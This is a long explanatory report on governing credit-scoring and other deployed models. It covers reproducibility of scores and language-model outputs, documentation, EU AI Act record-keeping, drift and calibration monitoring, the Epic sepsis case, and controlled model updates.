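The 212 values for each of the 10,000 monthly applications are worth storing even when the raw data are already in a database, because a feature recalculated in 2026 can differ from the one the model used in 2025. "Missed payments in the past 12 months" now covers a different period. The vendor may have replaced the model behind its income estimate. The credit bureau may have removed the applicant's disputed debt. In that case, the recalculated score is 7.9 percent and the refusal looks like a malfunction, although the model worked correctly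 on the data it received.

The safest course is to save the values at the moment of scoring. The alternative is a bi-temporal database, which records two dates for every fact: when it was true and when the organisation learned it. Staff can then look up what the lender had on record on 14 October 2025 about her debts on that date. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, built an audit log on this idea for financial uses of language models. It records the version of the document collection and the passages used for each answer, so that a later replay does not depend on the current documents.

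### The same model on another machine

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This hardly matters for a typical credit model, because only an applicant almost exactly on the threshold could get a different decision. Many such models are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. *TreeWalker* (2026), a program for running these models quickly, matched a reference program exactly on all 30.2 million rows tested with one popular type of boosted tree, on two kinds of machine, as long as it added the trees in the same order. In a separate test on another type, its scores differed from correctly rounded ones on 7 of 117,096 rows, by less than a quadrillionth.

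Larger differences appear when engineers convert a neural network to a more compact number format to make it faster. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted five image and text models for different software. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed a decision. One tool's default setting, also nominally 32-bit, changed 0.11 percent of one image model's decisions. The biggest effect came from 8-bit conversion, which uses a sample of inputs to choose how to round. Two conversions that used the same recipe but different samples of 256 inputs disagreed on 3.4 percent of images for one model and 4.2 percent for another. A model with a single score and a threshold may behave differently, but at the lower rate the lender would see about 340 changed decisions a month. The lender should archive the converted file it runs, because the original and the conversion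 recipe are not enough to recreate it.

### When a language model takes part

If the underwriter who upheld the refusal had first read a language model's summary of the applicant's bank statements, the version would include much more than a model file. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the state of such a system as its goal, conversation history, retrieved material, available tools and surroundings, such as databases and the time of day. To replay a run, staff have to save an exact copy of the full text that went into the model, including the instructions and retrieved documents, along with the tool list and whatever the tools returned. Changing one sentence of the instructions creates a new version, even if the provider has not changed the model.

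Fixing all this still may not reproduce the output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which removes deliberate randomness. But a server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can alter the rounding in the model's calculations. If two tokens have almost the same score, the model may then pick a different one, and everything after it can change. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that answered a prompt alone and then in a batch of eight identical prompts. The two answers first differed at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 matched the original answer, so the effect is hard to predict.

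Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often this happens on commercial services. They sent the same 100 requests to four providers in ten sessions over two days, asking each model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. The median share of identical rankings between two sessions on the same day ranged from 74 to 88 percent, and it was almost the same for sessions on different days. The test was strict, because one swapped pair counted as a failure and many of the solutions were nearly tied. In a separate test of one service, about 95 percent of repeats agreed on the top choice. An underwriter would care more about that figure, but a different top choice in one case out of twenty is still a lot if the output affects loans.

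Zhu and Zhang found that a model name does not identify a fixed version, and that a provider's "fingerprint" of its server setup could be missing, keep changing, or stay constant while the answers varied. A dated version from the provider fixes the weights but not the software that serves them. Running a model in-house gives more control, but results can still vary. On one such server, even with software designed to make results independent of batch size, repeated rankings differed 1.3 percent of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8 percent when it was busy.

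The number format used to run a model can also change its output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six small models in two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Repeated runs in one format were identical, but 49 to 100 percent of outputs differed between the two formats. An auditor whose copy uses the other format could therefore fail to reproduce an accurate log. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found much less divergence with 32-bit arithmetic than with 16-bit.

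Khatchadourian and Franco argue that regulated firms should prefer small models. In their tests on financial tasks at temperature zero, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, while one with 120 billion did so only 12.5 percent of the time. But they used only 16 runs per condition, and size may not be the cause, because the five models came from different makers and ran on different systems. Du and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, still changed its output on 59 to 70 percent of prompts when the format changed. The way a model is served seems to matter at least as much as its size.

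Outputs that differ in wording can still give the same result. On a set of programming tasks, Du and colleagues found that one model wrote identical code in both formats only 26 percent of the time, but the two versions either both passed or both failed the tests in 98 percent of cases. But on mathematics problems, the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right 19 percent of the time.

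Conversely, a stable result can hide a changed process. Khatchadourian ran language-model agents three times on each of 50 invented data problems in finance. One configuration reached the same decision in all three runs in 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had called the tool that alerts a human. The software also recorded "quarantine" by default when it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, and nothing in the log distinguished this from a real answer. When decisions varied, it overwrote the tools' results with empty lists, which removed the evidence an investigator would want most.

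For language models, the lender should treat the saved output as the evidence and a replay as a rough check. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) similarly advises researchers to record the model version, settings, date and any fingerprint, and to archive the raw outputs. The lender should also record the full input, every tool call with its result, and what the underwriter did with the summary.

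### Model cards and AI bills of materials

Registry entries are for the lender's own staff, while two other documents pass information between organisations. A model card, a format that researchers at Google introduced in 2019, describes in prose what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as datasets, base models, software and licences. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to check whether a product contains a faulty component. If a dataset turns out to contain stolen records, a lender with complete bills of materials can search them for every affected model.

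Nearly all popular public models have a model card, but the cards are often incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6 percent had a card and 75 percent had safety-related fields, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output. More popular models were no better documented. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90 percent covered architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80 percent contained nothing on interpretability.

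AI bills of materials seem even less complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 public models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and 20 of those points came from basic fields, such as a serial number, that every file had. Only 39 percent of the files named a dataset, 17 percent listed technical limitations and 10 percent contained a safety assessment. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful.

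Some of these gaps may come from the tool itself. It found no statement of intended use for any model, although model cards exist partly to provide one, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect the results. The study covers public models, so it does not show how well banks document their own. Even so, a lender that downloads a model to summarise bank statements should expect to fill in much of the record itself, and should not accept a bill of materials as complete just because the file is valid.

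### How long EU law requires organisations to keep records

The EU AI Act has separate rules for logs and for documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July.

| Article | Who | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
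| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality management records and the declaration of conformity for 10 years after the system enters the market or service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | The same as Article 19, for logs under the deployer's control |

Article 12 does not specify most of what a log must contain. The logged events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications and to monitoring the system. Only remote biometric identification has a list of minimum contents, which includes the time of each use and the input that led to a match. A credit log without input values might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 but be useless to the applicant.

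The six-month minimum is also too short for her. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would have lost hers eight months before she complained. It would have to argue that six months suited the purpose of a credit model, which seems difficult when borrowers take a year or more to default. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under EU financial services law, so other retention rules may apply. Colorado requires that records be kept for three years. A hospital or employer that uses a vendor's hosted system may not control any logs, so it should secure access to them in the contract.

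But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require. The AI Act leaves that rule in place, and the retention periods in its Articles 19 and 26 are subject to it. The lender therefore cannot use the Act to justify keeping every applicant's bank statements indefinitely.

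The lender can reduce the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each kind of record. Code, feature definitions, thresholds and approvals contain little personal data, so the lender can keep them for the full ten years. Decision logs contain a lot of personal data, and the lender should restrict access to them and keep them for as long as an applicant can bring a complaint or claim. It is harder to set a period for the training snapshot, because it holds the records of people who have no dispute with the lender. Removing names and account numbers helps, but may not make the data anonymous.

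If the lender has to erase one borrower from the snapshot, its hash will no longer match the one in the registry. Staff should record the date and reason for the erasure and add the new hash beside the old one. They can no longer repeat the original training exactly, but they can still reproduce the disputed score from the saved model file.

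## Monitoring a model in use

The lender's decision log records every input, score and result for the 10,000 applications the model handles each month. The lender can use it to reconstruct a single refusal or to see how the model treats applications as a whole. For the first few months, though, the log cannot show whether the borrowers repaid.

### What arrives at once and what arrives late

Within seconds of an application, the lender can check for blank fields and impossible values, such as an age of 230. If the vendor's income estimates stop arriving and the software fills the gap with zeros, the model will refuse most applicants because they seem to have no income. At about 330 applications a day, a check that counts missing values before the software fills them could find the fault within an hour or two, while a monthly report might come after thousands of wrong refusals. By the end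 of each day, the lender also knows its approval rate and how often underwriters overrode the model.

Defaults take much longer to observe. A common definition of default is three missed payments within 12 months (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). Under that definition, a borrower who takes out a loan in December 2026 cannot default before about the end of March 2027, and the lender will not have full results for the December 2026 loans until December 2027.

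In the meantime, the lender can compare loans at the same age. If 3 percent of December's borrowers have missed a payment by March, and the usual figure at that age is 2 percent, something has probably changed. But early signs can mislead. A payment holiday would lower the figure without making anyone better able to repay, as the pandemic pause did for student loans.

### Input drift and concept drift

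Let *x* be an applicant's inputs and *y* the outcome (default or repayment). Input drift is a change in *p*(*x*), the mix of applicants. Concept drift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), the chance that an applicant with given inputs will default. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction and note that teams often use input drift in place of accuracy when outcomes are unavailable.

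Monitoring a model's inputs is a poor substitute for monitoring outcomes. If a lender starts advertising to recent graduates, the model's inputs will drift, but its predictions may still be accurate for them if the training data included enough similar people. If prices then rise faster than wages, borrowers with the same recorded income and debts may default more often. Only monitoring outcomes would detect this change, because the inputs look the same as before.

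Few published monitoring methods look for concept drift directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. Input drift was among the properties these sources monitored most often, but only two of them monitored concept drift.

### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure drift with the population stability index. They divide scores into bands and compare the share of people in each band now with the share when they developed the model:

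PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the expected share, *a* is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bands. The table applies the formula to 6,000 loans the lender approved in one month. The last two columns give the model's average prediction in each band and the default rate a year later.

| Predicted risk | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Average prediction | Actual default rate |
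|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2–4% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 4–6% | 30% | 25% | 0.0091 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 6–10% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 | 7% | 10.5% |
| All loans | 100% | 100% | 0.064 | 3.5% | 5.25% |

The index is about 0.064, below the customary alarm level of 0.1. More borrowers than usual are in the safest band, so the model predicts 210 defaults, compared with 240 under the expected mix. The actual number of defaults is 315. The index would be the same at any default rate because its formula does not include outcomes.

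An index below 0.1 is usually taken to mean no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these levels to a rule of thumb proposed by Lewis. The levels are the same however many loans or bands there are, although both numbers affect how far the index moves by chance. With 6,000 loans in four bands and no real change, the index would exceed 0.0013 in only about one month in twenty. The lender's 0.064 is therefore a real shift, even though it is below the alarm level. With 100 loans in ten bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time.

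Replacing the rule of thumb with a standard significance test creates the opposite problem. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a customer base of 100,000 rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, though few lenders would care about such a small change.

They also describe two measures that are easier to explain to managers. The first is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band and is 90 percent for the lender. The second is the largest relative change in any band's share, which is 50 percent because the safest band grew from 20 to 30 percent of loans. The lender can set its own limit for the second measure, and a stricter one where an inaccurate model would cost more.

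The lender should calculate the index for each important input as well as for the score, because shifts in two inputs can cancel out in the score. It also has to investigate the cause of any shift. If a new credit company checks everyone's file before a marketing campaign, each file gains an enquiry, and a model that counts enquiries will rate people as riskier although nothing else about them has changed.

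### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among people given a 5 percent risk, about 5 percent default. The lender checks this by repeating the validators' back-test on live loans once the outcomes are known. If the model were well calibrated, the number of defaults among the 6,000 loans above would usually fall between about 182 and 238, so 315 is clear evidence of a problem.

In this example the model still ranks borrowers correctly, since bands with higher predicted risk default more often. But every true risk is now one and a half times the prediction, so a borrower with a predicted risk of 7 percent has a true risk of 10.5 percent, above the lender's limit. The lender can correct this by recalibrating, which means adjusting the model's predictions to match the observed default rates. The lender needs to retrain the model only if the ranking has also got worse.

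By the time the lender has a full year of results for one month's loans, it has made another 72,000 loans with the same model.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

If the model has started to overestimate the risk of default for some of the 4,000 applicants the lender refuses each month, default figures will not show the error. Credit bureau files may show how some refused applicants handled loans from other companies, but those loans had different terms, and the people who obtained them may not be typical of all refused applicants.

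Alternatively, the lender can approve a few applicants at random from just above the threshold. If it accepts 100 a month with predicted risks averaging 11 percent, it will have 1,200 such loans after a year and should expect about 132 defaults. If only 96 borrowers default, a rate of 8 percent, the lender has been refusing people it would have wanted as customers. However, about 11 of each month's 100 borrowers will probably default, which harms them as well as the lender.

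For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Two groups described holding back a small share of cases, where the model still makes predictions but nobody acts on them. Two others said regulation or business risk ruled this out.

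A model can also change the behaviour it predicts. The lender's collections department may use the credit scores to phone the riskiest borrowers before they fall behind. Suppose the model predicts 81 defaults among 900 borrowers and the calls prevent 25 of them. The lender sees 56 defaults and may conclude that the model is too pessimistic. If it recalibrates downwards, collections will stop calling these borrowers and the defaults will return. Charging high-risk borrowers more interest can have the opposite effect, because the larger payments may cause some of the defaults that the model predicted. The lender therefore needs a record of what staff did with each score, and a comparison group where it can justify one.

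### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

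Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap came from the definition of the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. A monitoring plan should therefore define the outcome in advance, or the provider and the deployer may reach different conclusions about the same model.

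Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between the studies' results was due to chance.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

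False alarms remained common. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff. The study also left out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases at each site because the patients became ill within the first hour and had no blood count yet. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

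None of these studies shows drift. The first version may have performed badly at Michigan from the day it went live. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, so a hospital that compared alerts with diagnoses could have found the problem in months, much sooner than a lender could by comparing predictions with defaults.

### How organisations monitor in practice

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Of these, 77 percent said they monitored their systems, 47 percent mainly with automated tools and 19 percent by hand. About 40 percent needed at least three days, and some more than a week, to find and fix a problem.

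These figures probably make current practice look better than it is. The researchers recruited people through social media and a paid survey site, and anyone who monitored one model out of ten could answer yes. Respondents could also report only the problems they had noticed, and 11 percent neither monitored their systems nor knew of any problems. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring at all.

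Six of the seven focus groups run by Leest and colleagues named faulty data as a main source of failure. One team discovered after several months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the source data. Only two groups had diagrams showing how data moved through their systems, and most relied on memory. Several depended on other staff to notice odd results.

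Little evidence shows which monitoring tools work. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 described a monitoring method or tool. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of these, tests on stored data or in controlled settings in 24, and tests in live use in only nine. Most of the 45 were vendors' websites, so formal evaluation was more common among the academic sources than across all 78. The most common problems were difficulty tracing a fault to its cause, in 31 sources, and unclear responsibilities or missing skills, in 30.

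Medicine has the same gap. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of four databases that found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development, few of which monitored a system in live use. NIST held three practitioner workshops on monitoring in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods.

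### From alert to action

El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was easier to act on when it was tied to a route for correcting the problem. An alert therefore needs a threshold, a named owner, a deadline and a set of responses that the owner may use without asking permission. The lender's plan might look like this (the levels are illustrative):

| Signal | Alert level | Owner | Deadline | Response |
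|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values in a major input | Above 2% in an hour | Data engineer on call | 1 hour | Fall back: send affected applications to underwriters |
| Stability index, monthly | Above 0.1 | Credit analytics lead | 10 working days | Investigate |
| Missed payments after three months | A quarter above the usual rate | Head of consumer lending | 5 working days | Restrict: underwriters review predicted risks above 6% |
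| Defaults in any risk band | Outside the range of chance for two months | Credit analytics lead | 20 working days | Recalibrate |
| Serious errors that staff cannot isolate | Any case | Chief risk officer | Same day | Suspend the model |

In the worked example, the stability index would not have triggered an alert. But if missed payments had risen by half along with defaults, the lender would have restricted the model about nine months before the year's default figures were complete.

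*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends a similar range of responses to hospitals, from review to withdrawal, depending on the risk. Recalibration creates a new version, which needs approval under the lender's change controls. Suspension may lead to permanent retirement.

The lender has to test its fallback before needing to use it. An underwriter who handles 20 applications a day gets through about 400 a month, so sending all 10,000 applications a month to underwriters would take 25 underwriters. Going back to the previous version of the model is quicker, but it does not help if both versions depend on the same broken data feed.

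Too many alerts can be as harmful as too few, because staff stop reading them. If the lender tests each of its model's 212 inputs every month at the usual 5 percent significance level, it will get about 11 alerts a month when nothing is wrong. One team in Leest and colleagues' study reduced false alerts by acting only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values along with a shift in predictions. This suits problems that affect several signals, but the lender should keep separate alerts for signals that matter on their own, such as missed payments. It should also check important groups of applicants separately.

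Owners should record how they resolved each alert, including those that needed no action. If the credit analytics lead has dismissed the same alert six months in a row, either its threshold is wrong or nobody is investigating it.

### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, and must collect and analyse performance data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Act sets no alarm levels, so a provider has to choose and defend its own. For credit scoring, which the Act treats as high-risk, the duty takes practical effect in December 2027.

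The provider often depends on deployers for the data, since a company that sells a credit model does not see who repays. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on their internal governance. A bank that is also the provider can build the monitoring plan into its existing systems.

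Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. If the lender found its model had been unlawfully refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, it would probably have to report this even if the model's default predictions were accurate overall.

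## Controlling changes to a model

Recalibrating or retraining a model fixes some errors and can introduce others. Suppose that in April 2027 the lender's credit analytics team wants to replace version 4.2, which still predicts roughly the right number of defaults but has become worse at telling safer borrowers from riskier ones. The team proposes version 4.3, which it will retrain on newer loans while keeping the same inputs and 10 percent threshold.

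### The stages of a release

The team begins with a change request that states what will change, why, what effect it expects and which other systems use the scores. The inventory lists collections as a user of the scores, so collections gets a copy of the request. The team leaves the threshold unchanged because changing it along with the model would make it harder to tell which of the two had altered a decision.

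The team then retrains the model but keeps the loans from March 2026 out of the training data. Version 4.2 went live that month, and the lender now knows which of those borrowers defaulted within a year. For the replay, staff run both versions on all 10,000 applications from March 2026, using the input values saved at the time. A replay is quick and affects no applicants. But it bypasses the live data feeds, so it cannot detect data that arrives late or in the wrong format.

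To find such faults, the lender runs version 4.3 in shadow, meaning it scores live applications while version 4.2 still makes every decision. About 4,600 applications arrive in two weeks. If the versions disagreed on 5 percent of cases in the replay, they should disagree on about 230 of these. If they disagree on 600, either the live inputs differ from the saved ones or the mix of applicants has changed. Underwriters should not see the shadow scores, because they might act on them.

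Some evidence for this stage comes from robotics. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated robot through six rounds of upgrades, using 15 random seeds. When they installed upgrades without checks, the robot completed 72.9 percent of its tasks, but unsafe activations reached 60 percent by the final round. With staged checks, it completed 67.4 percent and had no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40 percent of upgrade regressions that were invisible in isolated tests. These percentages are weak evidence about credit models, but a lender's offline tests also leave out conditions that nobody anticipated.

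Next, the lender lets version 4.3 decide 5 percent of applications, or 500 a month. It assigns them by a fixed rule based on customer number, so that someone who applies twice gets the same version. This limited release would expose a serious fault. If the replay predicted an approval rate of 61 percent, a fall to 45 percent would be noticeable, but a fall to 59 percent could easily be chance. The lender would learn almost nothing about defaults for months, because it would expect only about a dozen from each month's 305 approvals, spread over the following year.

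OSFI expects institutions to get approval before they implement a change to a model. Because the limited release is used to decide real applications, the committee should approve it before it begins and then decide separately on the full release.

The lender also has to decide in advance what would make it go back to version 4.2 and who may order the rollback. It must keep the old version's model file and keep its data processing running. Even then, a rollback can fail. Qin and colleagues' robot recovered in 79.8 percent of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. A successful rollback also doesn't undo decisions already made. If the lender withdraws version 4.3 after ten days of full use, it will have decided about 3,300 applications. At the rate in the replay below, version 4.2 would have approved 66 of the people whom version 4.3 refused. The lender should find them and reconsider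 their applications.

### Which of the 500 changed decisions need review

In the replay, version 4.2 approves 6,000 applicants and version 4.3 approves 6,100. Version 4.3 approves 300 people whom version 4.2 refused and refuses 200 whom version 4.2 approved, so the decision changes for 500 people, or one applicant in twenty. A summary would show only the approval rate rising from 60 to 61 percent.

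Some changes are inevitable near a threshold, where a score that moves from 10.1 to 9.9 percent turns a refusal into an approval. To see how many changes mean little, the team can retrain version 4.2 on its original data with a different random starting point. If that alone changes 180 decisions, a good part of the 500 may have nothing to do with the newer loans. The team can then sort the cases:

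| Type of change | Refused, now approved | Approved, now refused | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores within one point of the threshold | 210 | 140 | A random sample |
| Larger move, for a reason given in the change request | 60 | 35 | A sample, to check that the reason applies |
| Larger move, no known reason | 30 | 25 | Every case |

The team should review the 55 unexplained cases first because they may share a fault, such as a change in how the model handles blank fields. The team should also check whether the changes mainly affect one group of applicants. If people over 60 make up 15 percent of applicants but 40 percent of the new refusals, a sample chosen only by size of score change could miss that difference.

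The lender has repayment records for only one of the two groups whose decisions would change. It lent to the 200 people whom version 4.3 would refuse, and 24 of them defaulted. That rate of 12 percent is above the limit, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 percent. The lender has no such records for the 300 people whom version 4.3 would newly approve, because it turned them down. If their average risk is 8 percent, as version 4.3 predicts, about 24 of them will default, and if it is 12 percent, about 36 will. The lender could limit the size of these loans for the first year.

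Reviewers should also look at large score changes that leave the decision the same. An approved applicant whose predicted risk rises from 3 to 9 percent still gets the loan, but the collections team may treat that borrower differently.

### Limits on how much an update may change

A more accurate version of a model can still reduce the joint performance of the model and its users, because it makes new errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and defined compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three high-stakes tasks they tested.

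Their remedy changes what the training procedure minimises:

total penalty = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets the weight of the extra penalty. Setting *λ* to zero gives ordinary retraining. A higher value keeps more of the old version's correct answers but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Unlike a simple cap on changed decisions, the extra penalty does not preserve the old version's mistakes. If version 4.2 has been wrongly refusing 400 people a month, a rule that at most 1 percent of decisions may change would stop the lender from correcting most of those refusals in one release.

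The measure can mislead in lending. Of the 6,000 people version 4.2 approved, 5,760 did not default. Version 4.3 would refuse 176 of those 5,760, which the measure counts as new errors, giving a compatibility of 5,584 out of 5,760, or 96.9 percent. But if the 200 newly refused applicants really have a 12 percent risk of default, the lender's policy requires refusing them, even though most would have repaid. A limit on unexplained changes suits the lender better. The limit might be 0.3 percent of decisions, or 30 in the replay. The team would then have to explain at least 25 of the 55 unexplained cases before release.

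### When a change creates a legally new system

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before release. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act treats the modified system as new, so it needs another assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, however, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

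CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a hiring tool. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and has it analyse video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Four smaller changes are harder to judge:

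| Change to the hiring tool | Reason it might count | Reason it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all vacancies | The provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs | The data and functions stay the same |
| HR retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | HR uses settings that the vendor provides, and no code changes |
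| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly | The initial assessment may have anticipated such upgrades |

The answer in these cases depends largely on what the provider planned for, so CERRE does not settle them. A provider that describes a wide range of future changes at the start will need fewer new assessments later. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider checks before release whether the range is too wide. The lender's version 4.3 would probably fall outside the definition if its documentation provided for yearly retraining within stated limits. Without such a plan, the lender would have to judge whether the changes in accuracy or in outcomes for different groups affect its compliance. The Act sets no threshold for the number of changed decisions.

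A credit model launched before December 2027 also loses its exemption from the high-risk rules if its design changes significantly, which the Act's recitals treat as in substance the same as a substantial modification.

The limited release may also create legal problems in the EU. CERRE points out that regulators could treat a test of an updated system on some live users either as research or as deployment of the modified system. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and participants' informed consent. A lender that quietly assigns 5 percent of applicants to an unassessed version would meet few of these requirements.

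The definition also applies to one system at a time, and CERRE uses a hospital example to show what that can miss. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its rating goes to a second system, which suggests anaesthetic doses, and to a third, which monitors patients on the ward and sets tighter alarm limits for those at high risk. A fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds. The risk system's provider then recalibrates the system on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people.

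Suppose the old version overstated the risk for many patients over 80. The new version correctly gives them a lower rating, and the ward system responds by loosening their alarm limits. The ward system's developers had tested those limits on patients with the old ratings, so it may now miss some who are getting worse. The hospital is less safe, even though nobody has substantially modified any of the four systems. The hospital could prevent this by replaying old cases through the whole chain before it accepts an update to any part. The lender needs to do the same with collections, since a new credit score can change who gets a call from collections.

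Official guidance on this is late. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025) listed guidelines on substantial modification among those it would develop during 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the draft the Commission published in May covers only the classification of high-risk systems. The guidelines on modification do not appear to have been published by early December. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

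CERRE recommends that routine changes normally stay outside the definition of a substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. To prevent abuse, it also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from excluding routine changes, are among the members that gave support or input to the series, although the author takes sole responsibility for the paper.

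### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and it had to deal with frequent updates earlier than most regulators. It responded with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make and how it will develop, test and release them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer that follows the plan can then make those changes without a new application. Ferrario and Hatherley note that quality controls and monitoring of real-world performance accompany the plans.

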